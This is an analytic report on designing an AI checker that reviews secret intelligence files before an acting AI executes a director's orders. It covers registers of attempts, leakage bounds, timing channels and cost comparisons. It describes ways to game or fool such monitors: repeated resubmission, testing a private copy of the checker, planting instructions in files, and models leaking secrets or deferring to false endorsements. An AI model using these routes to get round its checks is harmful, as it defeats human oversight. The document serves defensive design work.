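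But the director can change the file between attempts. If the AI tells him in its first refusal that the report doesn't explain how he chose the eleven names, he can write an explanation. If his chance of success rises by five percentage points after every refusal, from 15% on the first try to 35% on the fifth, he has about a 77% chance of succeeding within five tries. Withholding the reasons for a refusal would slow him down, but it would also stop an honest director from correcting an omission.

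Because instances of one model tend to make the same mistakes, requiring three of them to approve every order would add little protection. A second model from a different developer would probably add more, though both would still read the same slanted file.

If the director has his own copy of the checker, he could test a thousand versions of the file in private and submit only the best one. Shumailov and colleagues mention a similar difficulty. Complete hardware attestation favours models with public weights, since outsiders can then inspect what is running, but public weights also let an adversary work out on his own computer how to fool the model. Secret weights seem better for a checker. Assessors can examine the model under supervision and publish its fingerprint, which is all the hardware attestation needs. The project would have to keep the director's engineers away from the weights,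 which may be hard if they built the model.

### A sealed register of attempts

The natural fix is to keep the memory outside the checker. An office that the director doesn't control would keep a register of every order submitted, including those the checker blocks and those the director withdraws. Each instance of the checker would still start with no memory and retain nothing afterwards, but the office would add relevant register entries to the file that the instance reviews.

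This departs from what Shumailov and colleagues had in mind. They wanted the model to be stateless partly because a model without memory cannot treat people differently based on their earlier dealings with it. That makes sense when a model settles a question between two companies, but a checker ought to treat a director differently if he has tried the same order four times in a few days.

The register would itself hold secrets, and the more it can catch, the more it would reveal to a thief.

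| Entry in the register | What it helps to catch | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the order and its file | The same order submitted again without changes | Almost nothing |
| Time, and who submitted it | A burst of attempts | When secret operations begin |
| Coded names of the people affected | An order split up person by person | Who is under suspicion, if the thief can break the code |
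| Short description of the action | A plan split into different steps | That an operation exists, and roughly what it is for |
| Verdict and reasons | A search for a lenient reviewer | Weak points in the evidence |

Fingerprints alone are too weak, since changing one comma in the order produces a completely different fingerprint. Coded names are more useful: software could replace each employee's name with a code computed from the name and a secret key. The same person would always get the same code, so the office could see, without reading any names, that one group keeps appearing in different orders. Unlike the attesters' fingerprints, the codes can't include fresh random data, because the same employee would then get a new code every time. Anyone who steals the key can compute the code for every employee in the project and look up who is on the list, so the key should be in a separate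 device that computes codes but never reveals the key.

Descriptions are harder to disguise. "Suspend access" might be safe to record, while "suspend access of staff who handled the embassy file" would reveal to a foreign service that its spy was under suspicion. The office could describe each order using a fixed list of twenty or thirty categories and leave the details in the original file, but it would then miss some connections between orders.

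The director must not be able to remove his failures from the register. Duddu and He use a Merkle tree to cover many results with one signature, and the same structure would work here. Software computes a fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. The office gives that last fingerprint to the oversight board every evening. If someone later deletes or alters an entry from that day, the final fingerprint will no longer match the board's copy. The board learns nothing about the entries, provided that each one includes some random data. Orders could still bypass the register, so the acting AI should reject any approval that doesn't come with proof of an entry.

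Earlier refusals should affect how much weight an instance gives to an approval. Suppose it starts with the usual 90% confidence that the director is honest, and that a legitimate order passes 90% of the time and an illegitimate one 15%. If the order passes on the first try, the confidence rises to about 98%. If the same order failed four times before it passed, and the errors were independent, the confidence falls to about 1%. That figure is far too low in practice, because an honest order that confuses one instance would probably confuse the others as well. The calculation still suggests that an approval after several refusals should count for very little without new evidence.

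A reasonable rule would allow one resubmission, with a written statement of what is new and why the director left it out before. Assuming the reviews are independent, an illegitimate order has about a 28% chance of passing in two tries, roughly half its chance in five. After a second refusal, the order would go to the overseer and a different model, and the director could not withdraw it and resubmit it under another name. The rule should also cover his deputies, because otherwise he could have each of them submit the order once.

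Entries should expire, because a register that grows for ten years becomes an attractive target. A harmful plan could take longer than any fixed period, so the office might keep the full entries for a year and then only the coded names and verdicts. It should also show each reviewer instance only the entries that overlap with the order it is reviewing. Ordinary software can find the overlaps from the codes, so the reviewer never has to read the whole register.

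## Limiting what the verdict reveals

If the checker erases everything after a review, it still has to send out a verdict. That verdict depends on the secret, since otherwise the checker wouldn't need to see it. Some information therefore always gets out, but the office that runs the checker can cap the amount by limiting how many different answers the checker may give.

### Counting the possible answers

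Suppose the intelligence agency knows which of the eleven employees is the spy. It names that person in the checker's copy of the report, but in the director's copy it writes only that the spy is one of the eleven. The director then has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of guessing the name.

Now he submits an order that suspends only six of the eleven. If the checker approves orders that cover the spy and blocks those that don't, he learns from the verdict which group the spy is in. His guess is then right one time in six after an approval and one time in five after a refusal, or 2 in 11 overall (about 18%).

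Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proves the general rule. If a program always gives the same answer for the same secret, and *n* possible secrets are equally likely, then *m* possible answers raise the chance of a correct first guess from 1/*n* to *m*/*n*. Measured in bits, the leak is

log₂(*m*/*n* ÷ 1/*n*) = log₂(*m*).

A yes-or-no verdict therefore leaks 1 bit. Picking out one person among eleven takes log₂(11) ≈ 3.46 bits, so three verdicts are not always enough, but four can be. The director would cut the list roughly in half with each verdict, from eleven names to six, three, two and then one.

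Two things complicate this: a language model may answer differently on two runs, and some of the eleven may look more suspicious than others from the start. A measure called maximal leakage accounts for both. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) defines it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an answer can multiply someone's chance of guessing any fact about the secret. According to *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019), it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so one yes-or-no verdict can at most double the chance of a correct guess. A director who was already 50% sure could still become certain.

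The bounds add up over repeated reviews. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that if one answer leaks at most *k*₁ bits, and a second leaks at most *k*₂ bits whatever the first answer was, the two together leak at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ bits. This holds even if the director writes his second order after seeing the first verdict, as he would when halving the list.

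The bound is attractive because it doesn't rely on the checker behaving well. Even a checker that tried to reveal the spy's name could leak at most 1 bit per review if it could only answer yes or no.

But leaking even a few bits can cause serious harm. Smith compares a program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits. Both have almost the same measured leakage, and which is worse depends on what the attacker can do with a guess. An order to suspend one named employee resembles the first program. The verdict usually only rules her out, but one time in eleven it reveals the spy's name to the director.

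### Fewer attempts and fixed answer times

Allowing only one resubmission makes it harder to push a bad order through and also protects the secret. The secret is better protected if the director may resubmit only after a refusal. He can then learn only which attempt succeeded, or that none did, so *k* attempts have *k* + 1 possible outcomes instead of 2ᵏ. Smith finds the same difference between guessing a password and binary search.

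| Verdicts allowed | Best chance of naming the spy if the director can always ask again | Best chance if the first approval ends the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 73% | 36% |
| 4 | 100% | 45% |

The director could get around a per-order limit by changing the action. After getting approval to suspend six people, he might ask to copy the files of three of them and call it a new order. The office should therefore use the register of attempts to count verdicts per secret as well as per order. Once verdicts based on one intelligence report have used up an allowance of, say, 2 bits, further orders that rely on it would go to a human overseer. An honest director in a long investigation would also reach the limit, so the overseer needs the power to raise it.

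Partial approvals can reveal many bits of information. If the checker may approve the order for any subset of the eleven employees, it has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible answers, or 11 bits, which is far more than it takes to name the spy. Even if the checker is honest and allows the suspension of only the seven recent arrivals, the director learns that the spy is probably one of them.

A short list of possible answers that treats all eleven accounts alike would reveal less. The checker could approve the order as written, approve only a 72-hour freeze of all eleven accounts, or refuse. Under the freeze, four people whom the evidence clears would lose access for three days to protect the report, which is unfair to them but may be worth it. Adding the third answer still reveals something, because two verdicts then have nine possible combinations instead of four, and the director's best chance of naming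 the spy rises from 36% to as much as 82%.

If a verdict came out as soon as it was ready, its timing could leak even more. Measured to the nearest minute within two hours, there would be 120 possible release times, which could reveal up to 6.9 bits, about twice what it takes to identify one person among eleven. A fixed release time reduces this leak to zero, provided that every review finishes by then.

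Some reviews will run late, and the delay itself can reveal information. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes software that delays a system's outputs to limit how much information their timing carries. A later paper on web services, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers), describes a system that releases answers on a schedule and moves to a slower schedule whenever an answer misses its slot. In a test, this kept the leak from 100,000 requests below 850 bits and added about 30% to the waiting time.

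A checking office could release verdicts after two hours, or after four or eight if the review runs over. Three possible times and two verdicts give six outcomes, which can reveal about 2.6 bits. The office could instead report every late review as "not approved" at the two-hour mark. The release time would then reveal nothing beyond the verdict, but the office would block some legitimate orders just because they were complicated.

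### Bare verdicts, listed reasons and free text

The director, the acting AI and any later auditor need different things from the checker. In this comparison, the list has seven reasons for refusal, and the free text has 200 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Output | Upper bound on the leak | What the acting AI gets | What the director gets | What a later auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
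| Approve or refuse | 1 bit | All it needs to act or stop | No idea how to correct a refused order | A count of refusals, with no way to tell good ones from mistakes |
| Verdict with a reason from a fixed list | 3 bits | The same | The type of fault | Patterns, such as repeated refusals for missing documents |
| Free text | About 2,660 bits | Little extra, and words it might mistake for instructions | Enough to correct or contest the refusal | An argument to test against the file |

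A refusal without reasons protects the secret best, but an honest director can't fix the problem or appeal, because he can't tell whether he left out something simple or the checker misread the report.

Restricting the checker to a fixed list of answers limits what its verdict reveals, but the verdict can still leak more than one might expect. With eight possible answers, a disloyal checker could use the listed reasons as a code and raise the director's chance of naming the spy to 73% in one review. An honest checker would reveal much less, though an answer such as "the evidence supports suspending fewer people" still discloses something about the secret file.

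A reviewer can find many faults in an order without seeing the secret file. The office could first give the order and the charter to a reviewer instance that never sees that file. Because this instance knows nothing that the director doesn't, it can explain at length that the secrecy has no end date, or that the director's lawyer left out half of a clause. The director can then correct the order before the secret review begins. The disadvantage is that this also helps a dishonest director correct the faults in his paperwork.

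In the secret review, the checker should probably give the acting AI and the director only its verdict, and send its written reasons only to the overseer. If the checker cannot judge the order, the director should see "not approved", and only the overseer should learn that the checker could not decide. If the director appeals, the overseer reads the reasons and decides what she can safely tell him. How much he learns then depends on her discretion, but she is already allowed to know the secret.

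The office should not rely on the model to give only permitted answers. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining those answers in a formal language and having a separate program enforce them. For a checker, that program would release only "approved" or "not approved" and replace any other output with "not approved".

### What models disclose by accident

Recent experiments show why a written rule against disclosure is no substitute for such a program. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave twelve open-weight models the invented records of three people and told them to disclose each record only to the person it concerned. A user then tried to get someone else's data with ordinary one- or two-sentence requests.

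The 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus disclosed something in 4% of cases when the user asked directly for another person's social security number and diagnosis. When the user instead stated a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, the rate was 95%. A director could try to get a checker to reveal a source in the same way, by naming the wrong one in his covering note.

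The correction request never worked on Google's Gemma 4 31B, but the model answered correctly 96% of the time when the user asked whether the other person was older. A filter that searches for names and numbers would not flag a one-word answer.

A refusal can itself reveal information. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning switched on refused to say for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If half the people in the records had a diagnosis, a refusal would mean a 75% chance that the person had one. The model had looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to answer. To avoid this, the office should use only what the person asking already knows to decide which questions are off limits.

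In an older test, commercial models were better at withholding secrets, but worse at releasing them to the right people. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios for *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* in which a model was allowed to reveal information only to a user with the correct password. Seven models from OpenAI and Google withheld the information from at least 99.8% of users without the password, but gave it to only 82–95% of those who had it. A checker that was equally cautious with its own overseer would sometimes withhold evidence she needs.

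Private details are much harder to keep out of a model's written reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models as assistants that held a user's personal details. They told the models to write placeholders such as "name" instead of the real details while reasoning. The real details still appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning traces, depending on the model. When made to reason for longer, three of the models revealed less private data in their final answers but put more in their traces. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age, then continued reasoning inside its answer and stated the age there.

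*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) scored traces and final answers separately for four models on 1,000 tasks each. In 11% of the 4,000 cases, the sensitive conclusion leaked only in the trace, and in another 71% it leaked in both. Otroshi Shahreza found that 3–49% of replies had trace-only leaks and that adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

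These rates don't predict how often a checker would leak. Most of the models are small or old by current standards, and users could question the model in the tests by Otroshi Shahreza and by Sam and colleagues, which the director can't do if he only submits an order. But when Green and colleagues removed private data from the reasoning, the models became less useful, so the office should seal the checker's reasoning trace rather than try to clean it.

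Duddu and He try to make free text safe enough to release. They train the model not to repeat sensitive passages, then have a monitor check each answer and paraphrase anything that still reveals them. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. However, they count an answer as a leak only if sensitive input appears in it, so a "yes" that confirmed the spy's name would probably pass.

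### Instructions hidden in the file

The secret file may contain instructions for the checker to approve the order or to name the source in its answer. The director could have written them, but so could a foreign service that expects an AI to read the intercepted messages and captured documents in intelligence files. A language model receives its own instructions and the evidence as one stream of text and can confuse the two.

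Green and colleagues found that a simple planted instruction could make models reveal their reasoning. Sam and colleagues wrapped requests in a fixed text that claimed, among other things, that the password rule did not apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash then withheld the secret from only 40% of users without the password, down from 100%. GPT-4o still withheld it from all of them, but also from most users who had the password.

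If the checker can give only two answers, a planted instruction to reveal the source's name can leak at most 1 bit. This restriction doesn't protect against a planted instruction to approve the order, because approval is one of the two answers.

Before the review, the office can use a separate instance solely to flag passages that seem to address an AI. If it flags one, the checker can review the file with and without that passage, and a different verdict would be a strong warning. Some flagged passages will be innocent, such as an intercepted email in which one official tells another to approve a payment.

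A planted instruction should go to the overseer as evidence in its own right, but it should not block the order automatically. Otherwise a spy who expected an investigation could protect himself by planting one in a document that investigators were likely to collect.

### Who classifies the checker's reasons

The checker's written reasons are a new document containing information that is already classified. US practice covers such documents. As Amack explains, an original classifier sets the classification of a new document, and a derivative classifier marks later documents that draw on it. Derivative classifiers are technical experts who compare a text with a guide to what is secret in their field.

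The safest default is to classify the checker's reasons at the same level and in the same compartments as the most restricted document in the file. A derivative classifier in the inspector general's office could then lower the marking on parts of them, using the classification guide of the agency that wrote the intelligence report. The director should not make this decision, since he could hide an embarrassing refusal from the board by overclassifying it. The checker shouldn't either, because a mistake in its reasoning could carry over into its marking.

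Software might help the human classifier, but tests suggest it cannot yet replace her. Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, trained language models to sort declassified government documents by their original classification level. The best type of model missed just under 30% of the top-secret documents. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that the human markings they treated as correct were uncertain.

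Earlier research looked for typical features of secret records. Schneier's *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets* reproduces the summary of a study of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that subjects such as military operations made classification more likely. Such features would be little use for screening a checker's reasons, because almost all of them concern sensitive subjects and the classifier has to find the one clause that points to the source.

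Wrong suggestions from software can also mislead experts. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (2023), Stites, Howell and Baxley showed 14 participants short excerpts about a weapon system. When software wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and highlighted the terms behind its decision, accuracy fell by 25% compared with no suggestion. A wrong label without an explanation caused no significant drop. In a second experiment, with only seven people and full-length documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy on classified documents and cut the time taken by 42%.

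The inspector general's classifier should therefore mark the text first and look at the software's suggestion afterwards. The software must run on the office's own machines. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out that sending a document to a cloud service to find out whether it is sensitive creates the exposure that the check is meant to prevent.

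### Sealing the full record

The review machine can encrypt the whole file, the checker's reasoning and its written reasons before the office erases the machine's memory. The machine then sends the verdict to the acting AI and, by a separate route, the encrypted record to storage that the director doesn't control.

The office can split the decryption key between the inspector general and, say, a judge, so that neither can open a record alone. It should pad every record to the same size, because a longer record would reveal that the checker had more to write about. The machine signs the verdict together with a fingerprint of the record, and the office enters both in the register. As with the attesters' fingerprints, the record needs random data, which software must add after the model finishes writing.

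The inspector also has to open some of these records occasionally, even when nobody complains, because a checker may reach the right verdict for a bad reason and get the next case wrong. Suppose the checker's reasoning is seriously flawed in 5% of reviews, and the inspector opens 20 randomly chosen records out of the 200 from two years of work. She then has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one flawed record (1 − 0.95²⁰). Opening 60 would raise this to about 95%, but each record she opens exposes a secret to one more person.

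The inspector's report to the board also depends on the secret, so she could limit it to whether the checker's reasons supported its verdict. If they did not, the board can suspend the checker without learning who the spy was.

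## Comparing the arrangements on one order

Letting the checker read a secret adds some risk of a leak, even with sealed records and a fixed list of answers. That risk is worth taking only if the checker stops enough of the bad orders that an attestation would let through. Nobody appears to have measured either quantity for orders like the director's, so the error rates and losses in this comparison are illustrative. The comparison is useful for showing how much those numbers can change before a different arrangement becomes the better choice.

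The order about the eleven employees could go through any of four arrangements. The checker could rely on attestation alone. A cleared human reader, such as a judge, could read the file and decide in the checker's place. The checker could itself read the file, as a cleared AI reader. Or it could read the file only after an attester has approved the order, which would then need approval from both the attester and the checker.

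### Errors, costs and the break-even leak risk

Suppose directors issue 1,000 orders like this one, and 100 of them are illegitimate. Attestation passes 95% of the legitimate orders and 60% of the illegitimate ones. The AI reader passes 90% of the legitimate orders and 15% of the illegitimate ones.

Attestation then approves 855 legitimate orders and 60 illegitimate ones, so the chance that an approved order is illegitimate is 60 ÷ 915 ≈ 6.6%. The AI reader approves 810 legitimate orders and 15 illegitimate ones, so the chance is 15 ÷ 825 ≈ 1.8%. But it blocks 90 legitimate orders, twice as many as attestation.

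To weigh these errors against each other, let a wrongful approval cost 100, a wrongful refusal 10 and a leak 50, in any unit. Before leaks, the average cost per order is

attestation: (60 × 100 + 45 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 6.45

AI reader: (15 × 100 + 90 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 2.40.

Letting the AI read the file reduces the expected loss by 4.05 per order. If a leak counts as a loss of 50, reading is the better arrangement as long as the leak risk it adds to each review is below 4.05 ÷ 50 = 8.1%. If a leak counts as a loss of 1,000, perhaps because it would get an informant killed, the threshold falls to 4.05 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.4%. Only the added risk matters, because an attester who reads the file could leak it too.

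A project could realistically test for the higher threshold, which would take about 36 simulated reviews without a leak at 95% confidence, compared with about 740 for the 0.4% threshold. The 3.5% rate from the deliberately provocative Atlas simulation falls between the two thresholds.

A 0.4% risk per order also adds up. An office that reviewed 100 orders a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one leak each year. In return, it would avoid four or five wrongful approvals a year. A government that rejects this trade is in effect judging one leak to be worse than ten wrongful approvals.

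If the attester and the AI reader make their mistakes independently, using both in sequence passes 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of legitimate orders and 0.60 × 0.15 = 9% of illegitimate ones. The cost before leaks is

(9 × 100 + 130.5 × 10) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.2.

| Arrangement | Legitimate orders passed | Illegitimate orders passed | Approved orders that are illegitimate | Cost per order before leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
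| Attestation alone | 95% | 60% | 6.6% | 6.45 |
| AI reader alone | 90% | 15% | 1.8% | 2.40 |
| Attestation, then AI reader | 85.5% | 9% | 1.2% | 2.2 |

The sequence also exposes slightly fewer secrets to the AI, because the attester has already rejected 85 of the 1,000 orders. However, it costs only 0.2 less per order than the AI reader alone, and small changes in the assumptions can eliminate that difference.

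### Inputs that reverse the ranking

The AI reader's advantage over attestation is much larger, but several plausible changes would still remove it. Each row in this table changes one input and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Change | Attestation | AI reader | Added leak risk at which they tie, if a leak costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 2.40 | 8.1% |
| Only 2% of orders are illegitimate | 1.69 | 1.28 | 0.8% |
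| Only 1% of orders are illegitimate | 1.10 | 1.14 | Attestation wins without any leaks |
| A wrongful refusal costs 100 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 0% |
| A wrongful approval costs 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0% |
| The attester passes only 20% of illegitimate orders | 2.45 | 2.40 | 0.1% |
| The AI reader passes 60% of illegitimate orders | 6.45 | 6.90 | Attestation wins without any leaks |

The comparison depends heavily on the share of orders that are illegitimate, and figures from real reviewers don't establish that share. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the US surveillance court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. It granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. Full denials alone come to 1.2%, and if that were the share of illegitimate orders, reading the classified reasons would have almost no advantage. Including partial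 denials raises the figure to 7%, and including modifications as well raises it to 39%.

British judges refuse applications even less often. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) authorises and inspects the use of covert powers in the UK. According to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), its judges refused 13 of about 7,200 applications, or 0.2%, and asked for clarification in 93 cases.

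A refusal rate differs from the share of bad orders, though, because it leaves out bad applications that judges approved, such as the ones on Carter Page, and those that officials never submitted because they expected a refusal. An order that shuts out a project's own overseers is also more suspicious than an average warrant. If the checker read secrets for every routine order, the project would probably be near the 1% row, where reading isn't worth it. If the checker read them only for orders that cut out the board, even 10% might be too low.

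A director who can choose which documents go in the file might get 60% of his bad orders past the AI reader. In that case, letting the AI read the file is worse than relying on attestation, even if nothing leaks.

Typed decision models would suit a checker that may only approve or refuse, because they return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of them as judges of paired answers. The decision models were 37 times cheaper than ordinary language models from 2026 but more biased. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. If that carried over to orders, such a checker might refuse an honest director because his covering note sounded frightened.

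### When two checks make the same mistake

Compared with reading alone, the sequence blocks about 40 more legitimate orders in every 1,000. To make up for that, the attester has to stop at least four or five of the 15 illegitimate orders that the AI reader would pass. An independent attester would stop six, only one or two more than needed.

Researchers measure shared mistakes by the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. With the error rates assumed here, the sequence loses its advantage over reading alone once the correlation reaches about 0.17, assuming the correlation is the same for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

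Correlations between AI judges can be far higher. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), language models chose the better of two chatbot responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A human attester may have quite different blind spots from the checker's, but if she asks a leading model to summarise the file, its mistakes could carry over into her judgement.

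This also weakens the case for adding a second model from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers, which supports using a different developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from different developers (0.42) and those from Google alone (0.40). Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that decision models and language models went wrong in the same places, and that passing cases from one to the other brought little improvement.

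The attestation can also cause mistakes if the AI reader sees it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check another AI's work, for example by opening a database to confirm that all 200 rows had arrived. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In most of the harmful reversals by Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

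On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming that bad work was good did less damage than notes condemning good work. That is somewhat reassuring, since an attestation would normally favour approval. But the sequence would still do worse than reading alone if seeing the attestation made the checker reverse just 5% of its refusals. In the experiment, a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), which included legal tasks, found that a model's tendency to abandon its own reasoning often depends on the endorser's apparent rank, so an attorney general's approval could be especially hard to ignore.

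The checker should therefore record its verdict before it sees the attester's conclusion. It could probably see a list of what she read before then, because a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as meaningless text of equal length. If she learned something that isn't in the file, such as how the report's author answered her questions, the office can add those facts afterwards and ask for a second verdict. The sealed record should contain both verdicts.

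### The cleared human reader

We have no sound basis for assigning error rates to the human reader, but we can calculate how accurate she would need to be to match the AI reader before counting leaks. If she wrongly refused 5% of legitimate orders, as the attester does, she could pass no more than 19.5% of illegitimate ones. A careful judge with a complete file might manage that easily, though a busy one might not.

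People who review documents very quickly may not be reading them in full. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied 33,465 warrant applications in Utah. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually. Based on the length of the documents, the paper estimates that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. Within a single district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than their colleagues.

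The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and used flawed methods. A high approval rate could also be correct if the police mostly submit good applications. Still, three minutes is not long enough to notice that four of the eleven employees joined too early to be the spy. The US surveillance court gets more time, because the government must normally submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider it.

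The number of orders matters for the same reason. A judge with two secret files a week can read both properly and call the people who wrote them. With 200 a week, she would have to skim, or the project would have to clear more readers and expose each secret to more people. IPCO authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024 with shrinking resources. It is exploring AI tools, but says it will keep a human involved and won't hand its decisions to AI.

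A human reader is easier to hold accountable than the AI checker, and so is a human attester. If the AI wrongly approves an order, the office that owns the checker has to answer for reasoning that nobody there produced.

Investigators can also examine a human reader's career, while a new model may have been in use for only a few months. But no public figure seems to exist for how often cleared people leak the files they read, so any percentage in the comparison would be a guess. Mishandling does happen. IPCO found that MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's domestic security and signals intelligence agencies, could not locate a considerable number of portable devices that might have held material classified as high as TOP SECRET. Most were encrypted or needed a PIN, so losing a device did not necessarily expose its contents.

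### Which orders suit which arrangement

A wrongful approval does more harm when the order is hard to undo. If it does no more harm than a wrongful refusal, attestation and reading perform equally well before leaks are counted, and any added leak risk from reading makes attestation the better choice. A leak does more harm when the file is more sensitive. If that harm is set at 5,000, the break-even risk is about 0.08%, and it would take some 3,700 clean test runs to show that the leak rate is that low. Delay does more harm when the order is urgent, which counts most against arrangements that need several people to read a file.

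| Kind of order | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo and not urgent | Attestation | Reading exposes a secret to prevent a small harm |
| Hard to undo, moderately sensitive, able to wait | Attestation, then an AI reader that can't see the attester's conclusion | The sequence lets the fewest bad orders through |
| Hard to undo and extremely sensitive | Human readers already admitted to the compartment | Testing can't show that the AI's leak risk is low enough |
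| Urgent and easy to undo | Act now, with an AI review within hours | A refusal can still reverse the action |
| Urgent and hard to undo | An AI reader, if it can finish in time | Several human readers may take days |
| Numerous and moderately sensitive | An AI reader, with human checks of sealed records | People with too many files skim them |

If an urgent order is hard to undo and the charter-checking AI can't finish its check in time, the acting AI should not carry out the order unless it is on the charter's short list of emergencies.

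In urgent cases, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* already lets a British official issue an interception warrant before a judge approves it. The official must then inform a judge, who decides within a set period whether to approve the warrant. Of 3,058 targeted interception warrants in 2024, 264 were urgent.

The parts of the order about the eleven employees belong in different rows. Freezing the accounts for 72 hours is easy to undo, so an attestation would be enough, or the acting AI could freeze them immediately and leave the review for later. Sealed copies of the files do little harm if nobody reads them. But once the director's staff have read what two employees wrote to the oversight board, that can't be undone, so that part should require both an attestation and a separate reading. Keeping the board uninformed is reversible at first but becomes less so each week, which is a reason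 to use the stricter arrangement for any extension. If the intelligence report relies on one living source whom a careless sentence could identify, human readers should replace the checker.

### Signs that the choice was wrong

A project will have to choose an arrangement before it knows the real error rates. Its overseer should then watch for evidence that the choice was a poor one:

- Directors call more and more orders urgent. IPCO's most urgent grade for communications data requests, which promises an answer within six working hours, reached 25% of requests in April 2024, more than double its share in 2019. Some authorities were misusing it. After IPCO intervened, the share fell to 18% by November.
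- A director offers a summary in place of the documents. Britain's foreign secretary did this in July 2024, when he refused to show IPCO papers that certain applications had cited. His successor released them in September. If this happens to an attester, her approval shouldn't count as evidence about the reasons.
- Attesters approve nearly everything within minutes. They may be good at recognising honest orders, but the overseer should check how many pages they opened.
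- The AI reader almost never disagrees with the attester. On the assumptions used here, it should refuse about 15% of the orders that she approves. A much lower figure could mean that the orders are better than expected, or that the checker has somehow learned her conclusion and is deferring to it.
- The number of orders jumps once review becomes quick. Tech Policy Press argues that the effort of seeking a warrant used to discourage police from making weak requests, and that electronic systems have removed this obstacle. A fast AI reader could attract weak orders in the same way and raise the share of bad ones.
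- The overseer keeps reversing the checker's refusals. By cost alone, the AI reader would still beat attestation if it blocked half of all legitimate orders, but no project would put up with that for long. Directors would start splitting orders up or describing them as routine.
- Reading the secret file rarely changes the verdict. The office can ask an instance for a provisional verdict from the unclassified evidence, then compare it with the verdict from the full file. If they match in nearly every case over a year, the office is exposing secrets for very little.
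- Details from a reviewed file turn up where they shouldn't. Even one case should stop further readings until investigators know whether the checker, the attester or someone else was responsible.

The overseer's office can measure wrongful approvals without waiting for a disaster by hiding 100 invented illegitimate orders among the real ones, provided that the acting AI never carries them out. If the AI reader passes 15 of them, its true rate of wrongful approval for orders of that quality is probably between 9% and 23%. The office should give the attesters some of the same files, because the 60% assumed for attestation is just as much a guess.
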